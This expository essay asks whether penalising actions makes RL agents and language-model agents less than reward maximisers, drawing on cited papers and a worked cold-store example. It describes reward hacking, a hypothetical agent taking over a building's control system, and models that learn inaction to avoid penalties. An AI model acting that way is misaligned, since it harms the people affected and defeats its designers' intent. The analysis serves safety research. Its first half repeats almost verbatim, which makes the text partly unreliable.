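# Whether rewarding minimal intervention can replace reward maximisation in AI agents

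## What it means for an agent to maximise reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns, by trial and error, which actions produce the largest total of a numerical score, called the reward. Engineers use it to train game players, robot controllers and language models. The reward seldom captures everything people want from the program, so strongly optimising it can cause damage that the total doesn't reflect. One proposed remedy is for the designer to subtract from the reward when the program acts or changes its surroundings, so that it scores highest by doing the job with the least interference. Whether this produces a different kind of agent, or the same kind with a different reward, depends on what "maximise" means, and people use the word in several senses.

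### States, actions and the total reward

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto give the standard description of reinforcement learning in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on the subject. They divide the world into an agent, which makes the decisions, and an environment, which is everything the agent cannot change at will. At each step, the agent receives a description of the current situation (the state) and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy gives the probability that it will pick each available action in each state.

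One of their examples is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. With a full battery, it can search for cans or stand still and wait for someone to bring one. With a low battery, it can also go and recharge. The robot receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. Standing still has a lower expected reward than searching. In general, doing nothing for a step (a "no-op") is formally an action, and a reward-maximising agent chooses it only when it scores at least as well as the alternatives.

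Training tries to raise a running total, so an agent may accept a poor reward now for better ones later. The total, or return, is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, lists two purposes for γ. A value below 1 keeps the total finite when the loop never ends, provided the rewards are bounded, and it gives more weight to rewards that come soon. With γ = 0.99, a prize of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. Since the environment and the policy may both involve chance, the figure to compare across policies is the expected return, the average over all the ways things could go. An optimal policy is one whose expected return no other policy exceeds. Sutton and Barto put forward the hypothesis that this scheme can express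 every goal, which is a good deal more controversial than the scheme itself.

The ordinary set-up, with a discount factor below 1, already favours short routes to a reward, but not necessarily ones that avoid damage. A robot that goes straight through a vase arrives sooner than one that goes round it.

### Minimising is maximising with the sign changed

It is tempting to think that an agent which minimises something has thereby stopped maximising. But for any quantity C, the policy that makes C smallest is the policy that makes −C largest. Sutton and Barto treat a hole of golf this way: each stroke earns −1, and the player with the highest return is the player who takes the fewest strokes. Control engineers, as Murphy notes, write costs where reinforcement learning researchers write rewards, and the set-up is otherwise the same. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*,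 use the two words interchangeably, because any strictly decreasing function of a loss has its highest point where the loss has its lowest. (A caution for designers: this is true of the objective as a whole. Rescaling each step's reward by some curve, before adding up and averaging, can change which policy comes out best.)

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that ran the chillers of a university campus and of a large building with shops, flats and a clinic. Its reward is minus the energy the plant uses in each five-minute step, so maximising the return minimises the energy used, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes. At every step the agent samples about 100,000 permitted combinations of settings and discards those it predicts will breach limits on the plant's sensor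 readings. Except when it occasionally explores, it then takes the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after an allowance for uncertainty. Alternating with a conventional rule-based controller, it saved about 9% of the energy at the campus and 13% at the other building.

This agent's purpose is to minimise energy use, but at each step it maximises its reward very thoroughly. The reward doesn't favour moderate cooling either. An idle plant would use the least energy, and only the limits, which are not part of the reward, rule that out. The word "minimal" in "minimal intervention" therefore doesn't determine what kind of agent results.

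### Three claims that share one word

The claim that an agent maximises reward may be about the training process, how the agent decides, or how an observer could describe its behaviour. A penalty on intervention can change any one of these without changing the others.

In policy search, one of the main families of methods that Murphy covers, a training algorithm adjusts the parameters of a neural network in whichever direction raises the expected return. The resulting network may turn a state into action probabilities in a single pass, without listing or comparing options. Training also falls short of the highest possible expected return. Maier and colleagues attribute this to the limits of what a network can represent, to training data that only sample the situations the network will meet, and to algorithms that halt before they find the best parameters. Any one of these is enough to make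 "the trained agent maximises its reward" literally false, even if the network has not picked up some other goal during training.

A claim about an agent's decision procedure describes how the agent chooses an action. The simplest such procedure is to take the action a with the highest Q(s, a), where Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking a in state s. The cooling agent follows a version of this rule. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) reserves the word "optimizer" for systems that search through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective contained in the system itself. By this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure and can't be established from its inputs and outputs alone. The paper gives the example of a bottle cap, which holds water in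 a bottle very well because a person searched for a design that worked, but which does no searching itself. Training a network on reward can produce one that runs its own search, but it doesn't always. Used strictly, "maximiser" means an agent whose decision procedure searches for the option with the highest score and takes it.

The remaining claim, that behaviour looks as if it maximised something, is almost trivial. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* repeats the old observation that any behaviour, even that of a creature that just twitches, is consistent with maximising some utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes). Hubinger and colleagues construct such a function by assigning 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to everything else. Under this construction, the bottle cap maximises behaving like a bottle cap, and an agent that never acts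 maximises idleness. Because this description fits every agent, it cannot distinguish a restrained agent from a grasping one. It is informative only if one restricts the rewards it may use, for instance to rewards that depend on the latest step alone.

Even in toy settings, it is hard to infer an agent's mechanism from its behaviour. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate small text mazes to a goal square. Rotating or mirroring a maze made no significant difference to the model's performance, as one would expect of a system that heads for the goal. When they placed a key in mazes that had no door, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves went towards the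 key. The moves alone don't show whether the key was a second goal or the model was following a habit from other puzzles in which keys matter.

The team also trained probes, small models that decode a network's internal activity, and used them to recover a rough map of the maze and plans several steps long. The model's actions broadly matched both. This is better evidence than behaviour alone, but finding a plan inside a network is still weaker evidence than finding that the network compared plans by score. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) also distinguishes behavioural from mechanistic tests, and questions the assumptions behind both. A designer who watches an agent hold back learns something about its behaviour in those conditions, but little about whether it searches for a maximum.

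### Proxy rewards and the demand for agents that do less

This matters mainly because the reward engineers use doesn't fully match what people want. It is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal that nobody can write down in full. When a proxy is pursued hard, it tends to stop tracking the goal, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. The law comes from economics and is usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Maier and colleagues cite the standard example of an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that learned to circle endlessly, collecting checkpoint rewards, instead of finishing the race.

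*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two ways in which a designer can end up with the wrong objective. One is reward hacking, in which the agent earns reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might disable its own vision. The other is side effects, in which the agent does the intended task but causes damage along the way. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path, because the reward doesn't depend on the vase. The designer can subtract points for broken vases, but the room also has electrical sockets and walls, and no designer can list every possible disruption. The paper attributes side effects to objectives of the form "perform task X", which give no weight to the rest of the environment, so even a tiny gain on the task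 justifies a major disturbance elsewhere.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives two reasons for seeking a general solution to side effects instead of fixing each task separately. First, knocking over furniture is bad whatever the task, so a solution might carry over from one task to another. Second, disturbances should do harm on average, because the present state of a home or office already reflects the preferences of the people in it. These reasons lead naturally to penalising "change to the environment" itself, or to giving the agent a limited budget of it. At least in this literature, the demand for agents that do less comes from this reasoning.

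The argument is reasonable, but it depends heavily on the second premise, and sometimes the status quo is the problem that the agent was switched on to change. A penalty on impact is also itself a proxy. Amodei and colleagues conceded that avoiding side effects stands in for what people really care about, which is avoiding harm to others, and that nobody needs to avoid a side effect that everyone likes.

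### The cold store

Such arguments can be checked with numbers in an invented case. An agent looks after a refrigerated warehouse inside a larger building, and its proxy score measures how steadily the warehouse holds its temperature. The agent can wait, adjust the thermostat, rebuild the controller that runs the compressors, or take over the whole building's control system, which would let it divert power and ventilation from the other tenants. The true value is the figure the owners would give if they could see every consequence. The reference policy is a way of running the warehouse that the owners consider acceptable, such as a copy of what past operators did. It has a 1% chance of taking over the building's control system, which represents rare blunders and copying errors.

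| Option | Proxy score | True value | Actions needed | Reference-policy probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Adjust the thermostat | 8 | 8 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Rebuild the controller | 10 | 9 | 5 | 0.09 |
| Take over the building's control system | 12 | −100 | 20 | 0.01 |

Each proxy score represents the expected return that follows the choice. A plain maximiser compares 0, 8, 10 and 12 and picks 12, which means taking over the building. Compared with the option that scores 10, this raises the proxy score by 2 points and lowers true value by 109 points. The agent can make this choice without malice or a calculation error, because the score leaves out the other tenants.

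Goodhart's law is easy to miss here because the proxy is an excellent guide to true value among the three milder options. Suppose we draw options at random from the reference policy and keep only those whose proxy score reaches a cut-off. With no cut-off, the average true value is 3.01. It doubles to 6.02 with a cut-off of 8, then falls to −1.9 with a cut-off of 10 and to −100 with a cut-off of 12. The average proxy score rises throughout, from 4.22 to 8.44, 10.2 and 12, so anyone who watches only the proxy sees steady improvement.

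Maier and colleagues discuss the general version of this pattern, relying on theorems by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka. The outcome depends on the discrepancy between the proxy and the true goal, which in the cold store is 0, 0, 1 and 112. If extreme discrepancies are rarer than extreme values of the goal, selecting harder on the proxy keeps helping. If they are more common, selecting harder can become useless or reduce the true value, in the worst cases without limit. The proofs cover particular families of probability distributions. Maier and colleagues also judge, without proving it, that the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. Their other argument seems to me harder to dispute. Finding the turning point in advance would require a mathematical description of the true goal, and a designer who had one would not need the proxy.

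## What it means for an agent to maximise reward

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest total of a numerical score, called the reward. Engineers use it to train game players, robot controllers and language models. The reward seldom captures everything people want from the program, and a program that optimises it strongly can do damage that the reward doesn't measure. One proposed remedy is to subtract from the reward whenever the program acts or changes its surroundings, so that the highest total goes to the course of action that does the job with the least interference. Whether this produces a different kind of agent, or the same kind with a different reward, depends on what "maximise" means, and people use the word in several ways.

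### States, actions and the total reward

In the standard description of the problem, an agent and an environment interact in a loop. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning, define the agent as the decision-maker and the environment as everything the agent cannot change at will. At each step, the agent receives a description of the current situation (the state) and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent picks actions according to its policy, which assigns a probability to each available action in each state.

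Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* describes a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The robot can search for cans or stand still and wait for someone to bring one. When its battery is low, it can also go and recharge. It receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. Standing still has its own expected reward, which is lower than that of searching. In general, doing nothing for a step, which programmers call a no-op, is formally an action, and a reward-maximising agent chooses it only when its expected reward is at least as high as that of every alternative.

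Training tries to raise a running total, so an agent may accept a poor reward now for better ones later. The total, or return, is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, lists two purposes for γ. A value below 1 keeps the total finite when the loop never ends, provided the rewards stay within bounds, and it gives more weight to rewards that come soon. With γ = 0.99, a prize of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. Since the environment and the policy may both involve chance, the figure to compare across policies is the expected return, the average over all the ways things could go. An optimal policy is one whose expected return no other policy exceeds. Sutton and Barto put forward the hypothesis that this scheme can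 express every goal, which is a good deal more controversial than the scheme itself.

With a discount factor below 1, the standard set-up already favours short routes to a reward, but the shortest route isn't necessarily the least disruptive. For example, a robot that goes straight through a vase arrives sooner than one that goes round it.

### Minimising is maximising with the sign changed

It is tempting to think that an agent which minimises something has thereby stopped maximising. But for any quantity C, the policy that makes C smallest is the policy that makes −C largest. Sutton and Barto treat a hole of golf this way: each stroke earns −1, and the player with the highest return is the player who takes the fewest strokes. Control engineers, as Murphy notes, write costs where reinforcement learning researchers write rewards, and the set-up is otherwise the same. Maier, Maier and David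 (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, use the two words interchangeably, because any strictly decreasing function of a loss has its highest point where the loss has its lowest. (A caution for designers: this is true of the objective as a whole. Rescaling each step's reward by some curve, before adding up and averaging, can change which policy comes out best.)

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that ran the chillers of a university campus and of a large building with shops, flats and a clinic. Its reward at each five-minute step is the negative of the energy the plant uses, so maximising the return minimises energy use, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes. At every step the agent samples about 100,000 permitted combinations of settings and discards those it predicts will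 breach limits on the plant's sensor readings. Except when it occasionally explores, it then chooses the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, adjusted for uncertainty. In tests that alternated between the agent and a conventional rule-based controller, the agent used about 9% less energy at the campus and 13% less at the other building.

This agent's purpose is to minimise energy use, but at each step it maximises its reward very thoroughly. The reward does not favour moderate cooling, because an idle plant uses the least energy, and only the limits, which are outside the reward, rule that out. The word "minimal" in "minimal intervention" therefore does not determine what kind of agent results.

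### Three claims that share one word

The claim that an agent maximises reward may be about the training process, how the agent decides, or how an observer could describe its behaviour. A penalty on intervention can change any one of these without changing the others.

In policy search, one of the main families of methods that Murphy covers, an algorithm adjusts the parameters of a neural network in whichever direction raises the expected return. The algorithm does the optimising, and the resulting network may simply turn a state into action probabilities in a single pass, without listing options or comparing them. Training also falls short of the maximum return. Maier and colleagues attribute this to the limits of what a network can represent, to training data that cover only a sample of the situations the network will encounter, and to algorithms that halt before they find the best parameters.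 Any one of these is enough to make "the trained agent maximises its reward" literally false, even if the network has not picked up some other goal during training.

In the strict sense, a maximiser is an agent whose decision procedure, the process by which it chooses an action, searches for the option with the highest score and takes it. The simplest example is the rule "take the action a with the highest Q(s, a)", where Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking a in state s. The cooling agent follows a version of this rule. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) reserves the word "optimizer" for systems that search through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective contained in the system itself. Whether a system is an optimizer in this sense depends on its internal structure, and a record of its inputs and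 outputs is not enough to establish it. The paper's example is a bottle cap, which holds water in a bottle well because a person searched through possible designs, but which does no searching itself. Training a network on reward may or may not produce one that runs a search of its own.

The remaining claim, that behaviour looks as if it maximised something, is almost trivial. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* repeats the old observation that any behaviour, even mere twitching, is consistent with maximising some utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes). Hubinger and colleagues construct such a function by assigning 1 to whatever the system in fact does and 0 to everything else. By that construction, the bottle cap and an agent that does nothing both count as maximisers. Because the description fits everything, it cannot distinguish a restrained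 agent from a grasping one. It becomes informative only when one restricts the rewards it may use, for instance to rewards that depend on the latest step alone.

Inferring an agent's mechanism from its behaviour is hard even in toy settings. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate small text mazes to a goal square. Rotating or mirroring a maze made no significant difference to the model's performance, as one would expect of a system that heads for the goal. When the experimenters put a key in mazes that had no door, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. The moves alone don't show whether the key was a second goal or the model was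 following a habit from other puzzles in which keys matter.

The team also trained probes, small models that read a network's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of the maze and plans several steps long, both of which broadly matched the model's actions. This is better evidence than behaviour, though evidence that the network compared plans by score would be stronger still. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) also distinguishes behavioural from mechanistic tests, and examines the assumptions behind both. Watching an agent hold back tells a designer something about how it behaves in those conditions, but little about whether it searches for a maximum.

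### Proxy rewards and the demand for agents that do less

This matters mainly because the reward engineers use is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal that nobody can write down in full. When an agent pursues a proxy hard, the proxy tends to stop tracking the goal, a pattern researchers call Goodhart's law. The idea began in economics and is usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Maier and colleagues cite the standard example, an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that learned to circle endlessly, collecting checkpoint rewards, instead of finishing the race.

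*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two ways in which a designer can end up with the wrong objective. The first is reward hacking, in which the agent earns its reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might disable its own vision. The second is side effects, in which the agent disrupts something the reward omits while doing its task. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path. The designer can subtract points for broken vases, but the room also has electrical sockets and walls, and no designer can list every possible disruption. Amodei and colleagues attribute side effects to objectives of the form "perform task X", which give no weight to the rest of the environment, so even a tiny gain on the task is enough to justify a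 major disturbance elsewhere.

Amodei and colleagues had two reasons for seeking a general solution instead of fixing each task separately. Knocking over furniture is bad whatever the task, so a solution might carry over from one task to the next. They also expected disturbances to do harm on average, because the present state of a home or an office may already reflect what the people in it prefer. They therefore suggested penalising "change to the environment" itself, or giving the agent a limited budget for it.

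The argument is reasonable, but it depends heavily on the premise about the present state. Sometimes the present state is the problem, and somebody switched the agent on to change it. A penalty on impact is also itself a proxy. Amodei and colleagues conceded that avoiding side effects stands in for what people really care about, which is avoiding harm to others, and that nobody needs to avoid a side effect everyone likes.

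### The cold store

An invented example lets us check such arguments with numbers. An agent runs a refrigerated warehouse inside a larger building, and its proxy score measures how steady the warehouse's temperature is. It can wait, adjust the thermostat, rebuild the controller that runs the compressors, or take over the whole building's control system, which would let it divert power and ventilation from all other tenants. The true value of an action is the figure the owners would give it if they could see every consequence. The reference policy is a way of running the warehouse that the owners consider acceptable, such as a copy of what past operators did. It has a 1% chance of taking over the building's control system, which represents rare blunders and copying errors.

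| Option | Proxy score | True value | Actions needed | Reference-policy probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Adjust the thermostat | 8 | 8 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Rebuild the controller | 10 | 9 | 5 | 0.09 |
| Take over the building's control system | 12 | −100 | 20 | 0.01 |

Each proxy score can be read as the expected return that follows the choice. A plain maximiser compares 0, 8, 10 and 12 and takes over the building, which scores 12. A score that leaves out the other tenants is enough to cause this, without malice or miscalculation. Choosing this over the option that scores 10 raises the proxy score by 2 points and lowers the true value by 109.

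Goodhart's law is easy to miss here because the proxy is an excellent guide across the three milder options. Suppose we draw options at random from the reference policy and keep only those whose proxy score reaches a cut-off. With no cut-off, the average true value is 3.01. A cut-off of 8 doubles it to 6.02, but a cut-off of 10 lowers it to −1.9, and a cut-off of 12 lowers it to −100. Meanwhile, the average proxy score rises from 4.22 to 8.44, 10.2 and 12, so anyone who watches only the proxy sees steady improvement.

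Maier and colleagues discuss the general version of this pattern, relying on theorems by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka. The outcome depends on the discrepancy between the proxy and the true goal, which in the cold store is 0, 0, 1 and 112. If extreme discrepancies are rarer than extreme values of the goal, selecting harder on the proxy keeps helping. If they are more common, harder selection can become useless or reduce the true value, in the worst cases without limit. The proofs cover particular families of probability distributions. Maier and colleagues also call the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI, but this is a judgement, not a theorem. They argue more convincingly that finding the turning point in advance would take a mathematical description of the true goal, and a designer who had one would not need the proxy.

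They conclude that developers should limit optimisation itself, for instance by stopping training early. This weakens the selection, whereas penalising intervention changes what is selected for and leaves the selection at full strength. In the cold store either approach looks promising, since the disastrous option has the highest proxy score, takes the most actions and is the one the reference policy chooses least often. In real buildings, the disastrous option may not have all three properties.

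The designer of such a penalty therefore has to decide what to penalise, such as actions, effects on the world or departures from a reference policy, and how heavily to weigh it against the task. Choosing the weight can be difficult. For example, Luo and colleagues found it very hard to obtain specific penalty values for breaches of their chillers' limits, so they filtered out the settings that would breach them instead. The designer also has to ask whether the resulting agent is still a maximiser. Subtracting a penalty from each of the four proxy scores gives four new scores, and an agent that picks the option with the largest new score is following the same rule as before.

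## Charging the agent for each action

The simplest penalty on intervention is a flat charge. The designer picks a positive number c and subtracts it from the reward at every step on which the agent does anything other than the no-op:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) − c, if a is any action except the no-op

r′(s, a) = r(s, a), if a is the no-op

Charging for each action is attractive because the designer only has to count the agent's actions and needs no model of what it might break. But r′ is still an ordinary reward that depends on the current state and action, as r did, so an algorithm that trains an agent on r will train one on r′ without modification. Establishing what an added penalty can change in general requires formal proof, but the four options of the cold store already show most of what a designer will encounter.

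### Choosing the price

Subtracting c for each action in the cold store gives these scores:

| Charge per action | Wait | Adjust the thermostat | Rebuild the controller | Take over the building | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 10 | Take over |
| 0.3 | 0 | 7.7 | 8.5 | 6 | Rebuild |
| 1 | 0 | 7 | 5 | −8 | Adjust |
| 10 | 0 | −2 | −40 | −188 | Wait |

Taking over earns 2 points more than rebuilding but needs 15 more actions, so the agent takes over only if the charge per action, c, is below 2/15, or about 0.133. It rebuilds if c is between 2/15 and 0.5, adjusts if c is between 0.5 and 8, and waits if c is above 8.

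For the owners, charging too little is far worse than charging too much. If c is below 0.133, they get a true value of −100. Between 0.133 and 0.5 they get 9, the best available, and from there up to 8 they still get 8. So a cautious designer would set c well above the point where the agent stops choosing the takeover. But that point depends on the takeover's proxy score, and a designer who knew that score would presumably have forbidden the takeover outright. If the score were 40 instead of 12, the agent would take over at any c up to 1.68 and would never rebuild. If it were above 160, no charge could prevent the takeover without also making the agent wait, because the last option to stay ahead of waiting as c rises is the one with the highest score per action. Adjusting scores 8 per action, and a takeover that scores more than 160 over its 20 actions exceeds that.

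Jacq, Ferret and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy-MDPs*, worked out the general theory. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the formal name for the loop of states, actions and rewards.) They add a "lazy" action, which hands the step to a default policy, and charge η for every other action. They prove that the best agent takes control in a state only if

(highest Q(s, a) over all actions) − (average Q(s, a) under the default policy) > η

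where Q takes into account the charges still to come. In other words, the agent acts when the gain from acting exceeds the price. *Timing is Everything* (2022) builds the same comparison into the agent's structure, with one policy that proposes an action and another that blocks it when the expected gain doesn't cover the cost.

Jacq and colleagues also derive two limits on η. Below the lower limit the agent never uses the lazy action, and above the upper limit it never takes control. The upper limit is the largest gain, over all states, from taking the best single action instead of the default and then returning to the default policy. A designer can estimate it before training because the default policy is already available. The lower limit is harder to estimate because it requires a near-optimal policy for the problem without the charge. Both formulas contain only the proxy reward, so a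 designer can't use them to find the value of η at which the agent stops choosing harmful options.

The range of useful charges can be narrow. In one experiment, an agent in a small grid world had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a treasure, with an apple nearby as a minor distraction. Without a charge, the agent settled for the apple. With a charge of 0.03 it learned to get the treasure, and with 0.05 it never took control.

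On Atari games, the charge often lowered the score only slightly. The agent scored almost as high as a standard agent on *Gravitar* while controlling fewer than 10% of the steps, about 80% as high on *Zaxxon* while controlling fewer than 30%, and twice as high on *Frostbite*. But the default policy in these games presses buttons at random, so a "lazy" agent still moves a lot, and some of the improvement probably comes from exploration through random moves. A designer who wants restraint has to choose a harmless default. Even doing nothing, which usually looks safe, means losing the stock if a compressor fails.

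### When the charge is the only signal

If the charge is the agent's only reward, the agent's return is minus c times the number of actions it takes. The highest possible return is zero, which the agent gets by never acting.

Charging for each action can accidentally train an agent to fail in fewer actions. Many current methods for training language models are group-relative, meaning that the algorithm samples several attempts at the same task and makes each one more or less likely according to how its score compares with the group's average. If every attempt fails, the scores differ only because of the charge. Suppose four failed attempts take 2, 4, 6 and 8 actions, and the charge per action, c, is 0.1. Their scores are −0.2, −0.4, −0.6 and −0.8, and the average is −0.5. The attempt with two actions is 0.3 above average, so the algorithm reinforces it even though it failed.

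Lowering c doesn't necessarily help, because common versions of the method divide each difference by the group's standard deviation. The attempt with two actions then scores 1.34 standard deviations above average whether c is 0.1 or 0.0001.

Li and Shi (2026) studied this collapse in *RLVP* and called it the inaction trap. (Bojie Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that make phone calls and deal with customer service on people's behalf, so the company has a stake in the method.) In one experiment, they trained a 30-billion-parameter language model to prove theorems in the proof-checking language Lean, using only a penalty for each step the checker rejected. Success fell to essentially zero in all three runs, because a model that attempts nothing makes no errors. When they also rewarded good steps, two of three runs still collapsed and the third reached perfect success. Three other signals,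 all without a penalty, avoided the collapse in every run.

The combination they recommend is a penalty alongside a reward for the outcome. They tested it on TerminalBench, a benchmark in which an agent carries out tasks by typing shell commands, and penalised destructive commands such as deleting a directory tree or dropping a database. Over five runs with a 4-billion-parameter model, the results were:

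| | Outcome reward only | Outcome reward plus penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |
| Task success | 12.2% | 9.7% |

The model did less harm while doing about three times as much useful work, so passivity can't explain the drop in violations. The difference in success rates is within the noise, but this isn't very reassuring because an agent that fails nine tasks in ten has little room to get worse. Li and Shi acknowledge that the result needs repeating with a more capable model. On their own simpler administrative and customer-service tasks, success stayed high while violations fell almost to zero.

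They draw four design rules from their experiments:

1. Penalise specific actions that a program can check for, and not a lack of progress. Their slogan is "penalize commission, never omission", since an agent that takes no steps takes no unproductive ones.
2. Keep the reward for the outcome as the main reason to act, and never train on a penalty alone.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the acceptable alternative, so that training pulls the agent towards something.
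4. Make sure the acceptable behaviour occurs early in training, if necessary by adding a few demonstrations, and define it so that the agent can't fake it. When Li and Shi let the model judge its own violations, a false-alarm rate of about 6% was enough to make the penalty useless.

Li and Shi penalise only particular bad actions, so their results support something narrower than a charge on every action. A flat charge penalises the command that fixes the fault as much as the command that deletes the disk. When they tried a plain penalty per step on a chain of file-editing tasks, it made training worse.

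Specific rules can also fail if they have little to do with success. On a benchmark that simulates an airline's customer service, the model learned within a few training rounds to avoid breaking general rules of good practice, such as confirming before making a change, by not making the risky changes at all. Rules taken from the airline's own procedures didn't cause this inaction, but on average they did no better than the outcome reward alone.

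*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a fixed amount whenever an action produces an observation that the agent has already seen in the same episode. This penalises invalid commands, which keep returning the same error message, and loops such as walking back and forth between a fridge and a microwave. The paper reports fewer invalid and repeated actions on a household text game and a simulated shopping site. The penalty doesn't lead to inaction, which seems at first to break the rule about omission, but the reason is probably that an agent that stands still sees the same thing again and loses points for it. It therefore gains nothing by standing still unless it can end the episode early.

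### Charging language models for tool calls

Most recent work on charging agents for actions concerns language models that call tools, such as a search engine or a Python interpreter. The charged action is a tool call, and the closest equivalent to a no-op is answering from what the model already knows. The aim is usually efficiency, because each call takes time and money and adds text that the model has to process again on every later turn. The incentives are the same as when the aim is safety, though, and the quantitative results come from this work.

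*CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined 221 attempts by two Qwen3.5 models at GAIA, a benchmark of long questions that require several tools. In 83% of the attempts, the model made at least one tool call that it could have dropped or merged with another. A language model judged 68% of all calls removable.

A fixed penalty per call is a crude way to remove unnecessary tool calls. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and each call deducts 0.05. Six searches then deduct 0.3, so they are worth making only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 30 percentage points. On a hard question they may raise it by only 10, in which case the agent earns more by guessing. The agent then under-uses tools because the reward favours it, not because training failed.

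Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, make this objection to uniform tool penalties and let the charge depend on difficulty. For each question they sample 16 attempts, at least two of them with tools switched off, and define the difficulty d as the share of attempts that fail. They then multiply the reward for an attempt by

d + (1 − d)ε

where ε is 1 for an attempt with no unnecessary calls and shrinks towards 0 as calls exceed the smallest number used in any correct attempt. On a question that the model always gets right, d is 0 and the full discount applies. If three quarters of the attempts fail, an attempt with ε = 0.5 still keeps 87.5% of its reward.

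Compared with standard group-relative training, the method cut average tool calls by 18% to 25% on three small models and improved average performance by 7% to 10%. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, calls fell from 2.87 to 2.08 per question on tasks that require looking up facts, but barely changed on mathematics (0.96 to 0.99). Chen and colleagues also changed how the algorithm weights individual words, so the better answers can't be attributed to the penalty alone.

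*LightSearcher* (2025) penalises only the tool calls beyond the fewest that have already produced a good answer to the same question. *AdaTIR* (2026) also adjusts its penalty to difficulty. On a mathematics competition, it reports more than 3.6 times the accuracy per tool call of OTC, an earlier method with a uniform penalty. That comparison allowed each model at most one call per question, so it provides little evidence about longer tasks.

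When Ye and colleagues reimplemented the version of OTC for group-relative training, tool use collapsed on a model with 27 billion parameters, falling to 0.01 calls per attempt after 300 training steps. It did not collapse on their 4- and 9-billion-parameter models. They point out that the method measures waste against the shortest correct attempt in the current group, so the standard tightens as the model's attempts get shorter.

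Their own design changes the reward in several ways. Before training, they estimate how many calls each task needs and fix that as its budget. They then multiply the value of the answer by an efficiency factor:

reward = value × [1 + 0.5 tanh(γ(1 − u))]

Here u is the number of calls divided by the budget, with repeated calls counted twice, and γ sets how steeply the factor falls. The tanh function keeps the factor between 0.5 and 1.5, so saving calls can never make a wrong answer score higher than a right one. Subtracting a charge gives no such guarantee. At 0.1 per call, a correct answer that took 12 calls scores −0.2, which is worse than giving up immediately. (A small enough charge avoids this. With a limit of 20 calls, it has to be below 0.05.)

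They also add to u the share of the necessary evidence that the agent failed to collect. An agent that makes no calls therefore counts as having used one full budget, even if it guesses correctly. This penalises inaction, as does the design by Dupty and colleagues. They add a known successful attempt to each group so that the comparison stays informative when all of the model's own attempts are equally inactive.

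On GAIA, this raised the largest model's success rate from 51.3% to 57.4% and cut its calls per question from 10.7 to 5.2. The 9-billion-parameter model, on the setting that used the fewest calls, kept its success rate at about 40% while its calls fell from 8.3 to 3.4. More than half of that reduction came from attempts that had previously reached the 20-call limit, almost all of which had ended in wrong answers.

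However, a judge model classed 21% of the removed calls as necessary. The 9-billion-parameter model did worse on all four sets of simpler questions, where there were fewer unnecessary calls to cut. On 2Wiki, one of these sets, its success rate fell from 75.8% to 63.2% under the economical setting. The 4- and 27-billion-parameter models had no significant losses there. So even a carefully designed charge can make an agent use too few calls, and its effect on one size of model does not reliably predict its effect on another.

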